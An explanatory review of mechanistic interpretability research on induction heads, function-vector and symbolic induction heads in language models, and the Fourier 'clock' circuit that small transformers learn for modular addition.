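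This result describes how model size must grow with prompt length, and it rules out little at ordinary sizes. For example, if a layer has 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 16 bits of precision, multiplying these three values gives about 147,000, so the theorem doesn't exclude that layer for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The evidence that one-layer models fail in practice comes from training them. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two layers. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues, who had trouble training one-layer transformers on the task but succeeded with two layers.

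### A rule with variables

The A and B in the rule are variables that can stand for any token. If a text contains "A B", the best guess after the next A is B, but if it contains "A C", the best guess is C. A fixed table of what follows A, however large, can't do this because it has to give the same answer for both texts. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head pairs each token with the one before it as the model processes the text, and these pairings exist only in the activations for that text. The weights supply a way to test whether two tokens are the same and a way to copy one of them.

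To test this, Elhage and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. Knowing which tokens usually go together doesn't help the model on such a sequence. From the second repetition on, the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in the earlier copy. This is good evidence that the rule uses variables, because a lookup table of familiar phrases would have failed.

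The test for sameness is only approximate, however. A perfect test for 50,000 tokens would be a table with equal positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which has a rank of 50,000. The matching table has the same low limit on its rank as a one-layer head's tables, so tokens with similar vectors match each other to some extent, and some tokens probably match themselves better than others do. Copying is only approximate for the same reason. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) write in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the rule applies "regardless of what A and B are", but they qualify this in a footnote, where they write that the heads largely decouple A from B and that some may specialise in certain kinds of tokens.

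### Soft matching as a way of smoothing

A value of 0.71 rather than 1 is sensible in the worked example, because seeing B follow A only once doesn't justify putting all the probability on B. A 2026 analysis found that the soft version of the circuit closely resembles methods that statisticians developed for estimating probabilities from so little data.

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, trained transformers on Markov chains, which are random sequences where the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last k tokens. Every sequence had its own randomly drawn probabilities, so a model couldn't memorise them and had to estimate them from the sequence itself. Their general formula covers any k. For k = 1 and no start token, it comes to

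P(m) = (e^β N₁(m) + N₀(m)) / (e^β N₁ + N₀)

Here β is the score for a match, N₁(m) is how often m has come after the current token, and N₀(m) is how often m has come after some other token. N₁ and N₀ are the totals over all m. As β grows, the N₀ terms stop mattering, leaving only the counts of what came after the current token.

The same formula can be rearranged into a mixture of two simpler estimates, one based on what has followed the current token and the other on how common each token is overall. For A B C A with a score of 2, the mixture puts a weight of 0.615 on the first estimate, which gives B a probability of 1. It puts 0.385 on the overall frequencies, which are 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. The result for B is 0.615 + 0.385/4, or 0.71, just as in the table. (The paper leaves out position 1, which has no predecessor. The numbers here count it as a position that doesn't match.)

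Mixing estimates from longer and shorter contexts like this is called Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, which was a standard technique in language models that counted phrases. Those models usually used fixed mixture weights, but in the transformer the weights depend on the text. The estimate based on the current token gets more weight as more matches turn up.

When k is larger, partial matches count as well. With k = 2, an earlier position gets the most attention if both preceding tokens match, less if only one matches, and the least if neither does. This helps because exact matches for long contexts are rare. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) studies the strict version, in which attention is highest exactly where all k preceding tokens match, and proves that two layers are enough for any k.

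A special token at the start of the text gives the circuit a second way to smooth. If the head always gives this token a fixed score, and the token's vector is an even blend of the vocabulary, the effect is to add a small constant α to every count. When the matching is also very sharp, the estimate becomes

P(m) = (N₁(m) + α) / (N₁ + α|V|)

With α = 1, this is Laplace smoothing. For the sequence A B C A and a vocabulary of three tokens, it gives B a probability of 1/2 and A and C 1/4 each.

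The experiments used k = 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens. D'Angelo and colleagues compared trained models, including a standard two-layer transformer with MLPs, with a circuit whose weights they had set by hand. When the probabilities for different contexts were unrelated, a hand-set circuit with very sharp matching did badly on short sequences because it had too few exact matches to count. The trained models came close to the best possible predictions. They used the start token when there was one and partial matches otherwise.

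In a harder version, contexts that ended in the same token had related probabilities, so partial matches helped predict the next token. The trained models beat every method that only added a constant to the counts. A hand-built circuit with two adjustable numbers, one for each of the two preceding tokens, performed as well as the trained models. The trained models also gave more weight to a match on the most recent token than on the older one, which fits how the sequences were generated.

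The trained models matched the predicted circuit in their attention patterns as well as their outputs. But the data they were trained on is very different from English text. The head in the hand-built circuit also outputs probabilities directly, whereas a head in a language model is one of many components that add to the logits before the final softmax. An induction head in a large model therefore may not compute any of these estimates exactly.

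Based on this work, a more faithful rule for these models is "combine what followed A with how common each token is, and trust the former more as the evidence grows." It is harder to remember than "predict whatever followed A last time," but it is more accurate and still short. Models seem to learn it in stages. *Learning Source Structure* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments on Markov chains, describes transformers that started with uniform guesses, then learned overall frequencies, and only later learned to estimate what follows the current token.

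### Defined by what it does or by how it works

Elhage and colleagues identified induction heads partly by their mechanism. Working out the mechanism from the weights is much harder in large models with MLPs, and Olsson and colleagues wanted to know how much of the in-context learning in such models comes from induction heads. They therefore switched to a definition based on behaviour. A head counts as an induction head if it does two things on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

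- **Prefix matching:** it attends to the token that came next the last time the current token, or the last few tokens, appeared.
- **Copying:** its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Using random tokens rules out a simpler kind of head that attends to any earlier token that would plausibly come next. Real heads meet both conditions to varying degrees, but Olsson and colleagues found a clear group that met them far more than chance would explain.

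The mechanistic definition of an induction head requires a previous-token head in an earlier layer, K-composition between that head and the induction head, a matching table that favours equal tokens, and an OV circuit that copies. In the small attention-only models, every induction head had the matching and copying parts.

In other models, a head can meet one of the two definitions but not the other. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 has heads that do the same thing by "pointer arithmetic". GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the residual stream, so its heads can move positions as well as tokens. In A B C A, an earlier head attends from position 4 back to the matching A and copies its position, 1. The induction head then uses Q-composition to shift this by one and attends to position 2, where it finds B without using a tag from the previous token.

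At least two circuits can implement the same rule. A test on repeated random tokens can't distinguish them, but interventions can. Removing the tag at B's position would break the circuit with the previous-token head, while changing the position that the earlier head passes on would break the pointer version.

### How a bug led to a misreading

The account with one previous-token head came from a single two-layer model and oversimplified even that model. To find which heads feed into which others, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the matrices of each pair and measured the size of the product by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Their diagram showed one first-layer head feeding into the keys of the induction heads and no other significant composition.

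Olah later acknowledged that a bug in their software had led them to misunderstand these heads. To save time, the software changed the order of the matrices in each product. Moving a matrix from one end of a product to the other doesn't affect the trace, but it can change the norm, since for some matrices X and Y, XY is zero and YX isn't.

The software had in effect measured how much the induction head's queries use the directions the earlier head writes to. An induction head ought to do this, so the diagram showed its link to the previous-token head clearly and filtered out other kinds of composition. In the corrected diagram, that link is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues had already said that induction heads in other models could be more complicated than the minimal version, but they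 mistakenly thought this model had the minimal version.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a post from Redwood Research, found a similar problem in another two-layer attention-only model. The *Causal scrubbing* experiments took every path that a hypothesis treats as unimportant and replaced its activations with activations from a different text. If the hypothesis is right, this should do little harm. Replacing the entire output of the induction heads raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213 on tokens chosen because induction tends to help with them. The researchers then scored each hypothesis by how much of this difference it recovered:

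| What the induction heads use, according to the hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard account: the token itself for queries and values, the previous-token head for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
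| Also the full output of the previous-token head and of heads that attend to copies of the same token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

The standard account is least accurate about the queries. Several first-layer heads attend heavily to the current token and change its vector before the induction head uses it, whereas the standard account assumes that the induction head compares the current token alone with the tags. The improvement from including the last three tokens suggests that longer matches strengthen the head's response, so that it responds more strongly to X A after an earlier X A B than when only the A matches.

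A more specific version of the last hypothesis treats the heads that attend to copies of the same token as if they always attended to the current one, and it recovered 86%. That is a respectable result for a fairly simple description, although the description is no longer the two-head circuit. These experiments tested where the heads get their information, so the low score of 35% is weak evidence about the rule [A][B] ... [A] → [B], which could still predict the heads' output well when the circuit diagram is missing several connections.

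### What has to form before the head appears

A previous-token head helps with induction only if a later head uses its tags, and an induction head needs those tags to find a match. Training therefore has to build several parts that are of little use without each other. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how this happens in two-layer attention-only transformers. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The labels were assigned at random in each sequence, so the model could find the right one only by looking back.

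For a long time the model guessed between the two labels it had just seen and was right half the time. Then its loss dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 99.99%, at the same time as the induction heads formed. To find out why, Singh and colleagues fixed parts of the calculation at their correct values from the start of training and let the model learn the rest. They identified three subcircuits:

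- attending to the previous token and copying it forward
- matching the query to the right key
- copying the label to the output

When the model had to learn only one of these, its loss fell smoothly or nearly so. The long wait and sudden drop came from learning them together. A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why. Suppose a model has to learn three numbers a, b and c whose product should be 1, with a loss of ½(1 − abc)². The rate at which training increases a is proportional to

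(1 − abc) bc

If b and c are both 0.01, this is about 0.0001, so a hardly moves, and the same is true for the other two. Once all three have grown a little, each speeds up the others and the loss falls quickly. If b and c are already 1, a moves at full speed from the start.

The trained model had more induction heads than it needed. It was about 98% accurate with only its strongest induction head left on in the second layer, and about as accurate with only that head switched off. Three previous-token heads also supplied input to the induction heads, with no one-to-one pairing between them. Someone who removed one head at a time would have concluded that most of them did nothing. The extra heads seemed to speed up training, since models with only one second-layer head still learned the task but took longer.

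The timing of the sudden drop depended on the data. More kinds of characters delayed the matching subcircuit, and more labels delayed the copying one. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could therefore delay induction heads in language models, because there are more tokens to copy correctly.

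## How much of what large models do is induction?

An induction head copies whatever followed an earlier match for the current token, and even a two-layer model can learn to do it. In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that such heads might carry out most of the in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions that comes from the text in its prompt, with no change to its weights. If they were right, one short rule would explain a large share of what these models do with a prompt.

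The strict rule, [A][B] ... [A] → [B], cannot explain everything large models do, because they also translate sentences and answer questions whose answers don't appear in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues therefore suggested a looser rule, [A*][B*] ... [A] → [B], where A* and B* only have to resemble A and B. For instance, A* might be a French word and A its English translation.

### The evidence in 2022

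Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. They tracked this difference during the training of 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, it jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. A loss 0.4 nats lower means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability on average. After the jump, the difference hardly changed, and it was about the same in tiny models and large ones.

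Induction heads formed in the same window, and individual predictions changed as one would expect from copying. On the first paragraph of Harry Potter, a model became much better at finishing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Things that happen together need not cause each other, so the team also intervened in two ways. In the first experiment they changed the architecture, mixing each key with the key of the token before it:

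k_j → σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1, learned separately for each head. A head with these keys can attend to the token after A without relying on an earlier layer. One-layer models normally show little in-context learning, but with these keys they developed it, and two-layer models developed it sooner.

In the second experiment they removed attention heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in all. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning turned out to depend on induction heads. The team had no ablations for their full-scale models. They graded their own evidence as follows:

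| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, Olsson and colleagues relied partly on examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model copied random sequences and also attended to the matching word when the same passage appeared in another language. Another, given made-up lines that each followed one of four templates, put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. These heads clearly do more than copy literally, but a few hand-picked cases can't show how much of a model's in-context learning works this way. Olsson and colleagues found one alternative most compelling, that large models have room for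 other kinds of heads that combine information across layers, and that these might account for much of in-context learning.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

Most people who talk about in-context learning mean few-shot learning, where the prompt contains a few solved examples of a task, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and the model has to continue with "Cairo". Olsson and colleagues knew of this meaning but chose the loss measure because it was more general, and the choice turned out to matter a great deal.

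By 2024, two other groups had found a different mechanism for few-shot learning. They averaged the outputs of certain attention heads over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals, to get a single vector that represents the task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations made the model perform the task without any examples. The heads that produce it are called function-vector heads.

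In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head for function vectors, they gave the model ten examples with the answers shuffled, so the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced that head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. To score a head for induction, they used the usual test with repeated random tokens.

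In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score did not overlap with the top 2% by function-vector score, and in the rest the overlap was 5 to 15%. The two scores were still related, since a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing the top induction heads therefore also removes some heads with fairly high function-vector scores, which earlier ablations had not accounted for.

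When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks barely fell. In models with more than a billion parameters, it fell about as much as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads hurt accuracy badly, and the gap grew with model size. But on the loss measure from 2022, induction heads mattered more in models with more than 345 million parameters, so both teams could be right about what they measured.

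This experiment is least informative about heads that act as both induction heads and function-vector heads. When the researchers removed induction heads without sparing any that had both roles, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, and most of that effect came from the heads with both roles. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the effect to the function-vector role. That is plausible, but ablation removes the whole head, so it can't show which role mattered.

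The balance between the two kinds of head also depends on how a model is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that models that gain layers during training and models that run the same layers several times both rely more on induction heads than an ordinary model does. In all three, removing function-vector heads still hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did.

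### Training a model without a reward for copying

Induction heads could still be essential as a stage in training. Yin and Steinhardt found that they appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appear at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, but no head changed from function-vector to induction. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one.

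Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by removing the training incentive for induction. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one model, they left a token out of the loss whenever it and the token before it had already appeared together in the same text. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss, though the model still received them as input. The researchers call the method HAPAX, after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

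| | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, early in training | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads that ever score above 80% for prefix matching | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Accuracy on 34 few-shot tasks that call for a new answer | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

A third model, for which the researchers left out the same number of tokens at random, repeated random tokens 93.5% of the time. So the drop in copying came from which tokens they left out, not from having less training signal.

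The last two rows show that some of the ordinary model's few-shot success comes from copying. Many tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. On three tasks that use whole sentences, the ordinary model scored 39.2% with normal prompts and 4.7% when the right answer was missing from the examples. The HAPAX model's score rose from 9.4% to 18.1%.

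Function-vector heads still developed in the HAPAX model and still mattered for its few-shot accuracy. Both models also learned the tasks at about the same point in training. This is good evidence that the sudden arrival of strong induction heads is not necessary for learning them. The 2022 loss measure got worse during HAPAX training, even though the model's few-shot skills were growing. Even the ordinary model had no sudden jump on positions that copying can't predict. Most of what Olsson and colleagues saw in that narrow window was therefore probably the arrival of copying.

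However, HAPAX discourages copying rather than leaving the model neutral about it. Suppose that A B has occurred and A comes up again. If B follows, the method ignores that token, so the model gets feedback only when something other than B follows. It can lower its loss by finding the earlier match and making B *less* likely. Şahin and colleagues saw signs of this. Of the ten heads with the best prefix matching in the HAPAX model, six suppressed the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model. Some of the matching half of induction may therefore have survived with its effect reversed.

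The few-shot scores are also low in absolute terms, since both models are small by current standards. The main comparison used one training run of each model, but two further runs and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

### Tasks that do need induction heads

Induction heads still matter a lot when the task is to reproduce something in order. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, worked with Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They showed each model lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and then a new list to copy. They measured how often the model, having recalled one letter, went on to the letter that came next in the list. Mistral and Gemma did not learn the task reliably. The results for the other two, including the versions that their developers had trained to follow instructions,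 were:

| Model | All heads intact | 50 induction heads removed | 50 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Llama, base | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen, base | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The pattern is clear at 50 heads but less consistent at other numbers. Removing 25 heads at random from base Llama did slightly more harm (0.46 against 0.54), and removing 100 at random from the instruction-tuned Qwen made it fail completely.

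In another experiment, Bajaj and colleagues gave the models 500 common words in random order and then repeated one from the middle. The strict induction rule predicts the word that followed it the first time. The instruction-tuned Mistral gave that word a probability of only about 4%, and Llama hardly favoured it. Removing 100 induction heads from Mistral cut the probability to 1.4%, while removing 100 random heads raised it to 6.9%, perhaps because some other heads work against copying. The same kind of model that copies a list almost perfectly after a few demonstrations makes little use of a single match among random words. A rule for its behaviour would have to specify when to copy, which the induction rule does not do.

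In a text that mentions both San Francisco and San Diego, matching "San" alone isn't enough to predict the next word. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes induction heads whose attention adapts to the wider context. The researchers gave models synthetic token sequences with a hierarchical structure and then set the output of all induction heads to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

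### Copying a meaning instead of a token

The looser rule from 2022 requires heads that match or copy something more abstract than tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues found such heads in four open models and called them concept induction heads.

The researchers used words that consist of several tokens, such as "cardinals", which splits into "card" and "inals". A head that copies one token at a time should make only the next token more likely, while a head that copies the whole word should also make the token after that more likely. So they patched each head's output into an unrelated text and checked whether the later token also became more likely.

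Then they removed each group of heads from Llama-2-7b. Without the token-copying heads, the model quickly lost the ability to copy nonsense strings but could still translate words and give synonyms. Without the concept heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense strings. Removing either group barely affected its copying of ordinary English words, presumably because the other group can also do it.

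When a model without its token-copying heads had to repeat a passage, it started to paraphrase. Llama-3-8b, for example, replaced a short Python loop with a one-line expression for the same list. In another test, researchers took the output of the concept heads while a model was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted it into a run that was translating from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had evidently carried a meaning that was not specific to any one language.

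These results support the looser rule. Olsson and colleagues thought that the heads that copy random tokens also do the more abstract matching. Some do, but in Feucht and colleagues' ablations the two jobs depended largely on different heads. The looser rule is also harder to write down, because its B is now a word meaning, and specifying it requires finding the direction in the activations that represents that meaning.

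### A rule that never mentions the tokens

Concept heads still copy content from the prompt. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task where the thing to carry over is a pattern. The prompt consists of tokens drawn at random, with separators between them:

- iac ^ ilege ^ iac
- ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
- ks ^ ixe ^

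The first two lines have the form ABA, so the answer is "ks". Other prompts have the form ABB, for which the answer would be "ixe". Literal induction fails on the example above because the current token is "^", and "ks" has not followed any earlier "^". Llama-3.1 70B got 95% of such problems right after two examples.

Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves them in three stages:

1. In early layers, **symbol abstraction heads** work on the third item of each finished line. Such a head attends from the second "iac" to the first one and brings back where it stood in the line. The result means roughly "same as the first item" and leaves out which token that was.
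2. In middle layers, **symbolic induction heads** work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third items of the earlier lines and copy what stage 1 left there, which gives the prediction "the first item again".
3. In late layers, **retrieval heads** use this prediction to attend to the first item of the current line and copy the token they find, "ks".

Programmers would call the result of stage 2 a pointer because it holds the location of a value, not the value itself.

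### The causal mediation test

To find these heads, the researchers used activation patching with carefully matched pairs of prompts. Here is a shortened pair with ordinary words:

| | Finished line | Unfinished line | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (ABA) | cat dog cat | sun pen | sun |
| Run 2 (ABB) | dog cat cat | pen sun | sun |

Both finished lines end in "cat", and the right answer in both runs is "sun". Now copy the output of one head from run 2 into run 1. If the head carries the word "cat" or "sun", nothing should change, because these words are the same in both runs. If it carries "same as the second item", the answer in run 1 should switch to "pen", which is wrong in both original runs. The score for the head is

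s = [ℓ′(pen) − ℓ′(sun)] − [ℓ(pen) − ℓ(sun)]

where ℓ is a logit in the normal run 1 and ℓ′ is the same logit after patching. This is a clever design, because a head that only passes on a word from the other prompt can't produce a high score.

Retrieval heads should carry the word itself, so testing them requires a different pair of prompts. Both prompts follow the ABA pattern, but one contains "sun pen" and the other "pen sun". Patching a retrieval head's output from the second run into the first should change the prediction from "sun" to "pen".

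In Llama-3.1 70B, high scores appeared where the proposal requires them: at the third items in early layers, at the end of the prompt in middle layers, and for the word itself at the end of the prompt in later layers. The attention patterns also fitted the proposal. When the researchers removed heads in order of their scores, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to remove almost all the low-scoring heads from the same layers to get the same effect.

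Symbolic induction scores had almost no correlation with ordinary induction scores (r = 0.11) but a strong one with function-vector scores (r = 0.86). So on this task, the function-vector heads, which matter most for few-shot learning, seem to do a kind of induction over roles in a pattern instead of tokens. How much of a large model's in-context learning counts as induction therefore depends partly on the definition. Literal copying explains much of the reduction in loss on repetitive text but little of the few-shot accuracy. A broader definition covers more of in-context learning, but the rule is then no longer the one that researchers extracted from the weights of a two-layer model.

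### Which models have these heads

Yang and colleagues tested 13 models. All nine Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters, did the task nearly perfectly when given ten examples. They also had all three kinds of head in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had no clear symbol abstraction heads.

Size alone probably isn't the reason. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that even a two-layer model can learn an abstract template if its training data consist of such templates.

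The same three stages also appeared in letter-string analogies, which involve moving forwards or backwards through the alphabet, and in verbal analogies with synonyms or antonyms. The individual heads were not always the same. Their scores on the ABA task and the letter strings had moderate to high correlations, but the correlations for verbal analogies were lower and sometimes negative, even between synonyms and antonyms. The models seem to use the same general procedure across tasks, with partly specialised heads carrying it out.

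### What makes them emerge

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on a small version of the task, with one finished line and one unfinished line. For each rule, ABA and ABB, they averaged the activations at the third token over many prompts. Then they took a new ABA prompt, subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB average. The flip rate is the share of prompts where the network then gives the other rule's answer. A high rate means the network uses a representation of the rule that works for any tokens.

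For transformers of the same design as GPT-2 small, the flip rate depended heavily on how varied the training data were:

| What the researchers varied | Little variety | Flip rate | Much variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different training prompts | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
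| Tokens that occur in only one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

The last row is the most interesting for rule extraction. When each token always served as A or always as B, the models reached near-perfect accuracy on new prompts of the same kind, which they could do by remembering which tokens were As. Li and Webb then swapped the roles at test time. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while models with a much larger vocabulary still got the answers right. Testing the small-vocabulary models only on familiar data would have wrongly suggested that they used a rule about positions.

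With 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate also rose sharply when training continued long after the models reached high accuracy. The same network can therefore switch methods with little change in its ordinary test results.

The architecture mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seem useful for handling symbols, but the flip rate stayed at 90% or more. It was 100% even in a plain MLP without attention, although that network needed about twice as many training steps.

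These small models developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads that Yang and colleagues had also found. They applied the rule by keeping the two candidate tokens in separate subspaces of the residual stream and rotating those subspaces, depending on the rule, so that the right token ended up where the model reads its output. Li and Webb suspect that the other two kinds of head need a wider range of rules to develop. Their results explain how a model comes to represent a rule independently of tokens, but not where the rest of the circuit in large models comes from.

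### Variables, or something close to them?

Yang and colleagues see their results as evidence of symbol processing. A variable in a program has the same form whatever its value is, and the program can use it to fetch that value. The heads appear to meet both conditions. A decoder trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate on entirely different tokens. The retrieval heads attend to the first or the second item depending on what the middle layers predict.

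Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, adds causal evidence. Patching activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on prompts with no examples and from 17% to 88% on prompts with one. Patches from the induction stage worked even when the two prompts shared no tokens, which is hard to explain if the patches carry information about particular tokens.

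The same data also support a more cautious reading. The outputs of the abstraction and symbolic induction heads are more similar across prompts that share tokens, so they retain some information about the tokens. In an earlier version of their paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the model more likely implements "an approximate version of these computations". In the later version, they leave this question open. They point out that people also reason better about some subjects than others, and they leave to future work whether the remaining token information causes such effects in models.

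The low accuracy with one example is another reason for caution. A single line such as "cat dog cat" is enough to tell ABA from ABB, so a program with proper variables would need only one example, though a model may need more to work out that it should continue the pattern at all. Wessel found that the circuit was already working before accuracy was high, and that the contribution of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one and ten examples. This looks like a signal that gets stronger with evidence, much like the soft matching in ordinary induction heads.

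The main task is also very simple. It has two possible patterns, repeating the first item or repeating the second, so the middle layers need to pass on only one bit. A switch with two settings would pass the mediation and decoding tests just as well as a general system of variables. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, another version of Wessel's work, reports that adding a suitably scaled function vector to a prompt without examples raised accuracy to as much as 86% and largely replaced the induction stage. This fits a switch, which would need one fixed vector per pattern. The analogy tasks are better evidence for something more general, but the heads are also more specialised in those tasks.

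"Variable" seems a fair word for what these heads pass on in the ABA task, because changing it changes the answer in the predicted way for arbitrary tokens. The evidence for exact or general symbol processing is much weaker. Stated carefully, the extracted rule is that after several lines of three random tokens, all ABA or all ABB, a model completes the next line in the same pattern. The nine newer models follow this rule with high accuracy, but any claim about longer patterns or more meaningful words would need its own tests.

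## When a model does arithmetic, does it follow the rules people write down?

For the ABA patterns, researchers had to guess which rule a model might be following. For addition, they already have the rule taught in school, which is to line up the digits, add each column from the right, and carry a 1 whenever a column reaches ten. The answers are also easy to check. This makes arithmetic a fair test of whether a network has learned the rule people would write down or gets the same results another way.

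### Addition on a clock face

The best understood case is a tiny transformer that does modular addition, where counting starts again from zero at a fixed number, as on a clock. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. It quickly memorised the 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs it was trained on, but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

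The network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the pair of coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles. The network has only the coordinates to work with, so its attention and MLP layers combine them in the way that two school identities describe:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

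The last matrices compare the result with every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This is largest when c equals a + b modulo 113. Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c, they can be stored in the weights, and the last step is an ordinary matrix multiplication.

Take 10 + 5 on a 12-hour clock, with a single frequency and 30° per hour. The 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.50, −0.87), and the 5 is at 150°, with coordinates (−0.87, 0.50). The identities give

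cosine: 0.50 × (−0.87) − (−0.87) × 0.50 = 0

sine: (−0.87) × (−0.87) + 0.50 × 0.50 ≈ 1

The point (0, 1) is at 90°, which is 3 o'clock. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the margins between right and wrong answers are much smaller. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The trained network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and the one that is 8 too high gets about 1.4, because it scores high at some frequencies and low at others.

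### Checking the method inside the network

Nanda and colleagues tested this account on the intermediate values as well as the answers. The matrix that turns neuron activations into logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The predicted cosine or sine of a + b explains 93 to 98% of the variance in the neuron activations along those directions. Of the 512 neurons, 433 respond mainly to a single frequency.

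In ablation tests, removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits seriously hurt performance. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the formula does the task better than the network it came from. Removing the ten directions from the neuron activations made the network do worse than random guessing.

The training history shows that a network's answers can be a poor guide to what it has learned. Between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400, accuracy on new pairs hardly changed, but the network's performance on the training pairs came to depend more and more on the five frequencies. During this period, the same weights held both a memorised table and a developing general method. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only later, as weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, removed the memorised answers.

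### The same sums by a different method

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. They named the method above the Clock. It has to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b, which attention makes possible because its weights depend on the input and multiply the values. When the researchers kept the attention weights the same for every input, the network still learned the task, but by a different method, which they called the Pizza.

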